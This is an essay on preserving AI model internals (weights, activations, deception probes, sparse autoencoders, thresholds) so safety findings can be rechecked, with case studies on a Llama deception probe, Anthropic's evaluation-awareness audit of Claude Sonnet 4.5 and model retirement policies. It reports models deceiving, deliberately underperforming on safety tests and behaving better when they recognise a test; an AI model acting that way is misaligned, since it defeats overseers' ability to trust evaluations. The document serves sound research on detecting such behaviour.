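# Archiving AI model internals so that safety findings can be checked years later

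## Model internals and the findings that rest on them

Archiving an AI model's internals means storing the numbers inside it and the tools researchers used to read them, so that somebody can repeat a safety test years later. The models are mostly large language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or parts of words). Most safety testing covers only what such a model writes or does. An evaluator sets up a situation, such as a chance to delete incriminating files, and records the response. But a model might behave well because it recognises the test, so some researchers also look for evidence inside the model.

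A safety finding is a claim about a model's safety that rests on stated evidence. When that evidence comes from the model's internals, checking the claim requires the internals the researchers measured as well as the paper. Those internals may no longer exist by the time someone tries to check.

### What there is to keep

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta released for anyone to download, has about 70 billion of them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, during or after training. The released Llama is one checkpoint, and Meta will have produced many others during training.

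Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. When Llama processes the words "The blue whale is the", every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Changing the instruction before those words changes the lists but not the weights. An activation dump is a file that stores these lists for a set of inputs.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score, w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and the weights w and constant b are fitted to labelled examples. If the examples are honest and deceptive responses, the fitting pushes the deceptive ones towards higher scores.

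A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with about 121 features active at a time. Features have no names after training, so somebody has to work out what each one responds to and write a feature label. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), feature 462980 is labeled "Fake or suspicious content" because it is active on false statements and invented terms. An automated pipeline wrote most of the labels there and staff overwrote some by hand, so a label is an interpretation and can be wrong. Labels can also be stored separately from the SAE. Goodfire pointed users to its online service for them. It also removed features it considered toxic before releasing the SAE file.

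### A probe for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear probe could detect deception from a model's activations alone. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and several teams have since rebuilt the probe on that model.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to build the probe's training data. The researcher presents a plain factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the responses are identical, only the instruction can account for a difference in activations. The researcher also leaves the last five tokens out of the training data. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal", the training data therefore don't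 show whether the sentence ends in "largest" or "smallest", and the probe has to detect the intention that the instruction created.

The tests were much richer than the training data and included role-play, a model concealing insider trading, and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the original range as 0.96 to 0.999.

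AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks responses. To raise an alarm, a monitor also needs a threshold, which by convention here is set so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary responses to Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The detection rate is the share of deceptive responses above that threshold, and for this probe it is in some doubt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute cite an original rate of 96% on the role-play test, which they could reproduce only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each response and sets the threshold that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all responses and took their 99th percentile, which gives long responses more weight. After correction, the rate fell to 73.2%.

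A few months earlier, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had rebuilt the same probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reading activations after layer 22 and using 1,000 Alpaca responses as controls. They got an AUROC of 0.963 and a detection rate of 86.7% on the role-play test, and considered this a match with the original. The same probe now has three reported detection rates on the same test set: 96%, 86.7% and 73.2%. The claim that the probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones still holds, since a threshold error does not affect AUROC. It is much less certain how many lies the probe would catch in use. Part of the spread may come from small differences in how the probe was rebuilt. For instance, Cooney and colleagues trained on the last five tokens of the shortened statements, while Natarajan and colleagues averaged over every token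 except the last five.

### The evidence package

A finding's evidence package is the complete set of files and records needed to test that finding again. Here is the evidence package for the deception probe.

| Object | For this probe | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, as released | Nobody can compute the activations again |
| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into tokens, and the chat format around them | "The last five tokens" may point to different text |
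| Prompts and responses | Honest and deceptive instructions, factual statements, test scenarios, the model's recorded responses | A retest uses different examples, so a different score proves little |
| Labels | Which test responses count as deceptive | There is nothing to score the probe against |
| Layer and token positions | After layer 22; which tokens, and how to average them | The probe reads numbers it was not fitted to |
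| Probe parameters | w, b and the constants that normalise the activations | A checker can test only a newly fitted substitute |
| Threshold | The cut-off value and the control responses behind it | The ranking can be checked, but not the detection rate |
| Code | Training, scoring and calibration scripts | Errors that the written description hides stay hidden |
| Software environment | Library versions, number format, hardware | Nobody can trace a small discrepancy to its cause |

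Some of these look like details that a competent researcher could fill in. The evidence is mostly against that.

A model's name does not identify its exact weights. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on a "Llama 3.1 8B" that was in fact a community variant whose refusal behaviour had been altered after training. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied lies that appear only when a small file of extra weights is added to Llama 3.3 70B, so reproducing them requires that file too. The tokenizer also matters, because Schwarz's probe reads the first 64 tokens of a request, after stripping the final punctuation and with no chat formatting, and a different tokenizer would put different text inside that window.

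Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B under many combinations of settings and found that the choice of instruction explained 71.0% of the variation in performance, compared with 5.8% for the layer, 4.5% for the set of facts and 0.3% for the choice of tokens. A package that recorded only "honest and deceptive instructions" would omit the exact wording of the prompts, even though the choice of instruction had the largest effect on performance.

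Those small percentages are averages, though, and the choice of layer can matter much more on a particular test. Al Zami and colleagues looked at cases where Llama denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. A probe at layer 20 scored an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing. A probe fitted the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of the 139 at the standard threshold. Depending on which layer and measure a record preserved, a later reader could conclude that the method ranks answers backwards, works or is useless.

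Refitting a lost probe is not a safe substitute for keeping the original either. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe kept fixed from one prompt with a probe refitted for another. Both were perfect on held-out honest examples, but on the same deceptive trials, with the same model weights, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. If the original parameters had been lost, a checker could have refitted the probe, passed every validation test and still reported the opposite result. The parameters can also include more than w and b. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the probe's input is activations reduced to 256 dimensions, so the reduction step has to be kept as well.

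The threshold should be archived with its calibration data, because the number alone can be misleading. Schwarz set one threshold using the scores of 100 harmful requests, aiming to catch about 95% of them. On Llama, this threshold blocked none of 250 harmless requests from a standard test, but it blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones.

Of these items, labels depend most on judgment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often unclear whether a response is strategic deception, role-play on request, or an honest answer from a model whose beliefs the prompt has changed. (Chughtai also co-wrote the original probe paper.) Labels can also be plainly wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model re-examine one public set of Llama responses, and it disagreed with the recorded correct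 answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies. The checking model can err too, so a future reader would need the individual responses and the rule that produced each label to settle such cases.

The threshold error is reason enough to archive the code. The method described in the paper was sound, so someone with only the paper could not have found out why their number was lower.

### When the model is closed

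The work above was possible because Llama's weights are public. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so people can use it through Anthropic's service, but only Anthropic holds the weights. Before releasing it, Anthropic examined its internals in what it believed was the first such audit of a frontier model. The main worry was evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it.

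Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint and used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. The team then took fourteen directions in the activations that seemed connected with evaluation awareness and pushed the activations the opposite way at every token while the model worked. Ten of these directions came from SAE features and four from contrasting prompts, such as a "fictional scenario" against a "real scenario".

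The unmodified model took no misaligned actions in 100 test scenarios, and remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, which is decent evidence that the intervention did more than just damage the model. However, the rate stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes, and Anthropic tuned the strength of the intervention by trial and error. It also could not fully rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. These results suggest that some of the model's good conduct in tests depended on recognising them, but that much of it did not.

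Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments behind this argument. The system card includes the feature labels, the contrasting prompts and some sample transcripts, but a retest would also need the weights of both checkpoints, the SAE, the fourteen directions with their strengths, the 100 scenarios, and the classifier that filtered out garbled responses. Users can test the model on their own scenarios until it is retired, but they cannot turn down feature 462980. Part of the analysis used the earlier checkpoint because the final one produced too few responses that did not mention testing, so even Anthropic would need more than the released model.

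Open research helps only partly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes to study the same phenomenon in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers released their code and data and put the computing time at about 40 hours on one GPU (the type of chip that runs such models), so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the work. Doing so would show whether probes can detect evaluation awareness in Llama, but it would not check the numbers for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

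### Why anyone would check again years later

The most common reason to return to a model's old internals is a dispute. One arose in 2026 over the threshold of the deception probe published in 2025, and there is a broader one about what such probes measure. Jayabahu points out that if a model is always honest in the training examples, "the true answer" and "the answer the task calls for" are the same label, so the fitted probe might be tracking either. A later below-chance score on a deceptive model therefore does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth. Such arguments can cast doubt on old results, and settling them requires the old activations or the means to recompute them.

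Another reason to archive model internals is that methods improve, and an old negative result may only reflect the methods available at the time. In the same study, a model trained by reward to deceive gave an AUROC of 0.006 with the usual kind of probe and 1.000 with a probe fitted on honest and deceptive contexts together. The second probe also had more examples, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. Al Zami and colleagues could try new detectors on Llama 3.3 70B in November 2026, almost two years after its release, because the weights were still available.

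The need would be more urgent if a deployed model deceived its users and did real damage after a probe had helped to clear it for release. Investigators would want to know whether the probe would have fired on the deceptive responses, whether its threshold was too high, and whether the deployed checkpoint was the one that passed the tests. Cooney and colleagues list this kind of after-the-fact investigation among the uses of lie detection. It requires the exact checkpoint rather than the next version of the model.

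Finally, developers judge new models against old ones. Anthropic was reassured that Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the same scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 in a similar way, and reported that the new model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. If an older model had scored better because it recognized that it was being tested, every comparison with it would contain the same error, and correcting that error would mean re-examining a model that the company may no longer offer.

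## Five ways to check a finding, and what each one needs

Researchers use "reproduce" to describe different kinds of checks. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the deception probe's 96% detection rate by copying an apparent error from the released code, while Casademunt and colleagues reproduced the probe by building their own version. Someone who got a similar score on a different model might also use the word. These checks need different files, and a finding can pass one and fail another, so it helps to distinguish five of them.

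| Check | What it needs | What a checker can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Paper, code, reported scores, sample transcripts | Contradictions, missing controls, conclusions that go beyond the numbers | Whether the numbers really came from the model |
| Recomputing from stored activations | Activation dump, labels, probe parameters, control responses | Mistakes in scoring, thresholds and statistics | Use of the wrong model or prompt when making the dump; behaviour on new inputs |
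| Rerunning on the same weights | Exact weights, tokenizer, prompts, original probe or SAE, code | Mistakes in collecting the activations; failures on new prompts | Whether the result is peculiar to one training run |
| Retraining the model or the tool | Training data, training code, settings, computing power | Results that depend on the luck of one run | Facts about the original, if the copy differs |
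| Testing another model | A clear statement of the claim, a comparable model, new labels | Claims that are too general | Whether the original finding was right |

### The deception probe, checked five ways

Reading the record takes very few resources, and a careful reader can often work out figures that it doesn't state. For example, Casademunt and colleagues also fitted the probe to Qwen3 VL 8B, a smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the role-play test they report an AUROC of 0.817 and a detection rate of 90.1%, with the threshold set on Alpaca responses as usual. Let f be the share of honest role-play responses that score above the threshold. The probe ranks a pair of responses correctly whenever the deceptive one scores above the threshold and the honest one scores below it, so the AUROC must be at least 0.901 × (1 − f). The threshold therefore flags at least 9% of the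 honest responses in this test, compared with 1% of everyday responses.

The same reader can't tell whether 0.817 is itself correct. Someone reading the original probe's code might have spotted the threshold error, but they would have needed a calculation to find that it made a difference of about 23 percentage points.

Stored activations are enough for that calculation. With the activations from the role-play and Alpaca responses, the labels and the probe's parameters, anyone could apply both the paper's threshold rule and the code's on an ordinary laptop without loading Llama. They could also try other probes if the file included the training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the original team compared several kinds, including logistic regression, the difference between average activations, and probes built on SAE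 features. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text. A complete file would let an outsider repeat most of that comparison, but the SAE probes also require the SAE.

Activations saved after layer 22 can't be used to examine layer 20, or to test how the model responds to a changed prompt or a suppressed direction. Recomputing statistics from them also wouldn't reveal that they came from an altered copy of Llama, because every statistic would still match.

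Rerunning on the same weights avoids these limits. Casademunt and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues did this, but both teams also refitted the probe. For this probe, refitting is probably harmless. The method is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best solution, so the same activations and settings give practically the same w and b. Refitting on different examples is riskier, as Jayabahu's experiment showed. A rerun also repeats any mistakes in the test set, such as wrong labels, and small numerical differences between machines can complicate the comparison.

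Nobody outside Meta can retrain Llama 3.3 70B, because Meta published the weights but not the training data. Even if Meta retrained it, the result would be a similar model, not an exact copy. Studying several retrained models would show whether models trained this way usually represent deception in a way that a linear probe can detect, but it wouldn't help an investigator determine whether one particular deployed model lied.

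Testing the claim on another model is much easier, and the results so far are mixed. On the larger Qwen3 32B, Casademunt and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.791 on the role-play test, compared with 0.963 on Llama. They tried ten pairs of instructions and every layer, then chose the combination that did best on the evaluation data, which should inflate the score. On TruthfulQA, a public set of questions with true and false answers, the two Qwen models scored 0.606 and 0.527, not far above chance. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were at chance on the smallest models, 70–80% accurate above 7 billion parameters, and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. Linear probes therefore seem to detect deception only in some models and on some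 tests. These results don't count against the original result on Llama, which was a claim about one model.

Researchers can also use an open model in place of a closed one. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Google's Gemini working as an agent through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and applied probes to GLM's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the falsified records at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Such a probe might be useful for monitoring transcripts. But the activations come from GLM processing Gemini's text, so the experiment can't confirm or refute a claim about what happened inside Gemini.

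### Reproducibility in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has its own definition. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to this chapter commit to making their model evaluations reproducible.

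The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results "using the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", so that other people can validate, reproduce or improve on them. This covers rerunning on the same weights, although the definition doesn't mention weights and the reader has to infer them from "conditions". Recomputing statistics from stored activations also fits, since it uses the same data and code. Retraining the model and testing another model don't fit, because both involve a different model. The Code separately requires "external validity", which concerns whether a test environment resembles real use, not whether a second model behaves like the first.

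The Code is looser about what counts as proof. A developer may show reproducibility through, for example, successful peer review or reproduction by an independent third party. It may also give the EU's AI Office adequate amounts of evaluation data, code and documentation, or use publicly available tools and standards. The Code joins these options with "and/or", so one might be enough. Peer reviewers usually just read the record, so a developer could satisfy a definition about rerunning even if nobody had rerun anything.

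The list of material for the AI Office includes the computing environment and the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities, but not weights, activations or probes. Another part of the Code calls for evaluation teams to have access to activations where appropriate, but that access is for carrying out the evaluation, and the Code's retention periods cover documentation.

### Whether a retrained SAE finds the same features

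Researchers would have less reason to store a tool if they could retrain it after losing it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how well retraining works for SAEs. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, differed.

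Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 3,000 in the other. To compare the SAEs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the reconstructed activations. Paulo and Belrose ran the matching separately on each kind of vector and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated).

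The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this standard. Two much larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The mismatch matters more because many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, though on average they were harder to interpret than the shared ones. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

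The 30% figure does not apply to every SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs and more in those trained for longer. The newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active, was less consistent than the older ReLU type, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to SAE training being a non-convex problem with many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. The deception probe, by contrast, has only one solution.

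Later work has partly defended SAEs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual features vary with the seed but the space they span does not. If that holds up, a retrained SAE would keep most of the information, and a result about a group of features might survive even though a result about one named feature would not.

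Other follow-ups are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues also cite Brzozowski and Chung, who found that apparent stability can be an artefact of how an SAE is initialised, and Chanin, who found that SAE benchmark scores vary more between seeds than assumed. Paulo and Belrose had raised a similar suspicion about a study that matched features across layers of Google's Gemma 2, because all the SAEs had started from the same seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

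So a new SAE could not safely replace the one used in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic lost the SAE that contains feature 462980, the one for fake or suspicious content, a replacement might have a close counterpart or might split the same idea among several features, and nobody could tell which without the original.

### How much two runs of the same training differ

Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and attribute whatever changed to the fine-tuning. In their own experiment on retraining, Chen and colleagues measured how much would change between two runs of the same fine-tuning.

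They took Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model, and trained it for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formed request to a piece of software. They repeated this with different seeds. To compare the resulting models, they ran 500 passages of text through each one and recorded which SAE features at layer 14 tended to be active together with which features at layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest links. They used the original model's SAEs throughout, so that differences between SAEs could not affect the comparison. The distance between two models is 1 − J, where J is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either.

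Models that differed only in the seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the original model and its fine-tuned versions were 0.057 to 0.061 apart. If x of the 10,000 links change, J equals (10,000 − x)/(10,000 + x), so a new seed replaced roughly 175 to 195 links and fine-tuning replaced roughly 295 to 315. Rerunning the same recipe with a new seed therefore produced a difference more than half as large as the one a researcher would have attributed to fine-tuning.

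The effect of fine-tuning was still visible in this comparison, because every fine-tuned model was further from the original than any two of them were from each other. The result held on Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs, and again when Chen and colleagues increased the number of reruns on Qwen from four to twenty. They also proved that k reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect looks. If fine-tuning changes nothing beyond the usual variation between runs, the original model is just one more member of the group, and each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out. The lowest possible p-value is 1/5 with four reruns and 1/21 with twenty.

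Other kinds of training were harder to tell apart from noise. Models trained by DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, were at the edge of the variation between their own reruns, and models trained with a small amount of reinforcement learning stayed within it. At layer 22, the top 1% of active features received 42.7% of the total link weight in the original model and 42.9% after reinforcement learning. An archive that held only the trained model would have supported the wrong conclusion that reinforcement learning caused this concentration. Checking a claim about what training changed requires the starting checkpoint, and preferably several reruns.

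When the team repeated a DPO run with the same seed and code, on a different machine with the same model of GPU, the second run diverged from the first. That is a good reason not to rely on a saved training recipe. The model was small and the training run was short, so we can infer little about a frontier model from the exact distances.

The study's baseline checkpoint for the reinforcement-learning experiments no longer exists. After submitting the paper, the team discovered that changing the type of GPU could move the results about as much as changing the seed, so they set out to rebuild everything on one type. They could rebuild only five of the six reinforcement-learning runs, and they had to abandon a planned analysis that was defined for all six. For another set of runs, which updated all of the model's weights, they deleted the checkpoints after measuring them and kept only the SHA-256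 hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. Someone who found a copy of a deleted checkpoint could use its hash to confirm that the copy was genuine, but couldn't rebuild the checkpoint from the hash.

The team released the graphs of links, with scripts that recompute the main statistics without a GPU. An early draft reported a standardised effect of −30.7 on a secondary measure, but they withdrew it because it came from dividing by a spread smaller than the rounding error in the stored similarity scores. The graphs were intact, so they could recalculate the measure at full precision. The files contain only the top 10,000 links, though, so nobody can use them to check for ties at the cut-off.

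Some mistakes are visible only in the training data. The team's plan for the DPO runs required each rejected answer to differ from the correct one. All 900 did, but they were all passages of the model's reasoning rather than function calls, so training would have taught the model about format instead of correctness. Someone who only checked that the data met the plan would have missed this problem. The team caught it before training and rebuilt the data.

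### When only the developer has the weights

Outsiders can usually check a finding about a closed model only by reading the record. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes closed models unsuitable for most research whose conclusions are meant to apply beyond the outputs collected.

The same name can refer to different models at different times. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions' scores differed by as much as 60%. Researchers can no longer use either of those GPT-3.5 versions, so they cannot repeat the test on them.

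It is also unclear what produced a given answer, because a chat service may combine the model with a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and other software. If the service gets better at arithmetic, the model may have improved or the company may have added a calculator.

Finally, users of a closed service see only text, not the model's activations or the probabilities it gives to words. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. A researcher could test whether the model has some grasp of the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's top choice of word does not provide this comparison, and asking the model to judge the two sentences is a different task.

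They conclude that a closed model is good enough to show that something is possible, or to produce a solution that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof. Evaluations and comparisons of closed models could in principle be reliable, but only if companies removed the obstacles above. Outsiders cannot study a closed model's internal mechanisms. Open weights are enough for evaluation and comparison, but only sometimes for work on mechanisms, which may also need the training data or earlier checkpoints.

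Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible. For safety findings, this often changes the question, because experiments on Llama cannot show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. Michaelov and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They agree that deployed products are the right thing to study when the subject is how AI affects its users or what harm it might do, and that a single example of harmful behaviour can matter in its own right.

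In such cases it matters less which component was responsible, at least until somebody has to fix the fault. The reply is right about what to study, but the results are no easier to check, because the problem of versions is just as serious. If a harmful response stops appearing, outsiders cannot tell whether the company repaired the fault, replaced the model or added a filter.

Some partial disclosures would help. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that they have done so. As of March 2026, they knew of no company that did all this. Companies could also offer the model without the surrounding software, and return the probability of any word a researcher specifies. In the meantime, researchers can record the approximate version and the date of each test, so that later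 readers at least know when not to expect the same behaviour.

These measures would mostly help people rerun behavioural tests. To check a claim about feature 462980, an outsider would probably need at least the stored activations for published prompts, the labels and the relevant SAE directions. They could then recompute the statistics without receiving the weights, but they would still have to trust the company that the activations came from the model it named. If the company also published a hash of the checkpoint, an auditor with access to the weights could later confirm that the file was the same and run the prompts again.

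## What happens to models when they are retired

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after releasing it, and requests to the model on Anthropic's own service now return an error. Until then, outsiders could run their own scenarios on the model and count how often it misbehaved. Anthropic had already retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June, according to its *Model deprecations*, a public list of retirement dates. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 4.5 against that older model, and outsiders can no longer test either one on Anthropic's service. Amazon and Google also offer Claude models and set some of the retirement dates themselves, so a model may remain available a little longer on their platforms.

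Retirement only ends access to a model through the provider's service. The weights are a separate matter, and what happens to them determines which of the five checks anyone can still carry out.

### Four states of an old model

An old model is silently updated if its name still works but requests go to a different model. It is retired but preserved if the ordinary service has ended but outsiders can still use the same weights. It is preserved but closed if the company keeps the weights but nobody outside can use them. It is deleted if no copy is left.

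| State | Example | Checks open to outsiders | Checks open to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently updated | Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose name now leads to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reading the record; recomputing from activations, if anyone published them; testing another model | All five, if it kept the old weights |
| Retired but preserved | Claude Opus 3, through Anthropic's service; Grok 2, as a download | The same three, plus rerunning on the same weights (new prompts only through a service, internals too with a download) | All five |
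| Preserved but closed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reading the record; recomputing from published activations; testing another model | All five, if it also kept the probes, SAEs and test data |
| Deleted | The fine-tuned Qwen checkpoints that Chen and colleagues measured and then erased | Reading the record; recomputing from published activations; testing another model | Everything except rerunning on the same weights |

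Retraining appears only in the last column because outsiders rarely have the training data.

A silent update is the state most likely to mislead someone repeating an old test, because the test still runs, but on a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. On October 8 it deprecated the model and began routing all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A script written in September to test 3.7 Flash would finish without an error in November but record the behaviour of 3.8 Flash.

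xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this to eight models at once, as xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* explains. Requests for Grok 4 now go to Grok 4.3 with its reasoning effort set to low. If the results differ from the published ones, the cause could be the new weights or the smaller amount of reasoning, and the checker no longer has Grok 4 to compare. Both companies describe the redirects in their documentation, so a careful checker can avoid the mistake. But customers may not have heard a consistent story. A developer's post, *LLM providers are retiring models faster than you can migrate*, reports that xAI's first email told them the requests would "no longer work", and that the redirect appeared only in a later update.

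For someone trying to check an old finding on a retired model, an error message is much more useful than a redirect to another model. Anthropic's service returns an error. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, Google's cloud platform typically does too, although the company's separate Gemini service redirects some requests.

Some model names are designed to point to different models over time. Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. If a paper gives only such a name and no date, readers can't tell which model was tested.

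Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has deleted a retired model or only closed access to it, and their options are the same either way. Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which could mean either. The difference matters to the company's own researchers and to anyone the company might later give access, such as an auditor.

### The withdrawal of Codex

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing code, three days later. Many studies relied on Codex. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the AI Snake Oil newsletter that week, counted 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. The article also warned that hundreds of papers would no longer be reproducible, which is more than it counted. Its search missed unfinished work and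 papers published elsewhere, but it would also have caught papers that mentioned Codex without using it, so about a hundred affected papers seems a fair estimate.

The main loss for these papers was the ability to rerun a test on the same model. OpenAI had never released Codex's weights, so outsiders had only studied its output. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but AI Snake Oil considered it worse in some settings. More fundamentally, AI Snake Oil pointed out that a result might fail to replicate on a newer model either because the original paper was wrong or because the models differ.

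After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex. The company would decide each application, and access would last "for a limited period of time". Nobody outside the company knew who would count as a researcher, how long approval would take or when access would end.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives March 23, 2023, as the shutdown date for four Codex models. But the main one, code-davinci-002, appears again in a group that OpenAI shut down on January 4, 2024, so it probably kept running for some users for another nine months. The list doesn't mention what happened to the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept or deleted them.

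OpenAI's treatment of old versions has improved since then. Its policy at the time was to keep fixed snapshots of its newer models for only three months, but the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted until March 2026. From January 2024, only existing users could access it, so for more than two years nobody else could check a result about that version. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version for shutdown on October 23, 2026. After that, none of the four versions in the prime-number comparison that Michaelov and colleagues describe will be available.

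### What five companies promise now

These are the companies' public policies in late 2026. The entries for Meta concern its Llama models.

| Company | Notice before retirement | Promise to keep weights | Access after retirement | Release of retired weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None in its deprecation policy | Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | None promised |
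| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime | None, except for Claude Opus 3 | None promised |
| Google | No general minimum stated | None in its model documentation | Errors on its cloud platform; some redirects on the Gemini service | None promised |
| Meta | No public policy found | No public promise found | Downloaded copies keep working | Weights available from launch |
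| xAI | No general minimum stated | None in its retirement notices | Old names lead to newer models | Grok-1 and Grok 2; Grok 3 promised |

OpenAI gives the longest notice, though it can shorten the period when safety or compliance requires. On June 11, 2026, it announced that it would retire the first version of GPT-5 six months later, on December 11. When OpenAI retires a model, customers lose any versions they have fine-tuned from it, including those used in studies that train a model to misbehave and then examine the result. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where users kept their tests, to close on November 30, 2026, so some researchers may have to rebuild the test as well as find the model.

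Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and lately it has given little more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days, and Claude Opus 4.5, which will be retired in January 2027, will get exactly 60. In 2025, Anthropic gave about six months' notice for both Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3.

The notice Google gives before shutting down a model varies widely. It gave 103 days for the Gemini 2.0 Flash models and 11 days for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. It gave none for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose redirect was already working according to the log entry that announced its deprecation. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, and said it would keep serving them "until further notice". On December 1, it announced further deprecations and redirects that affect those models too, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

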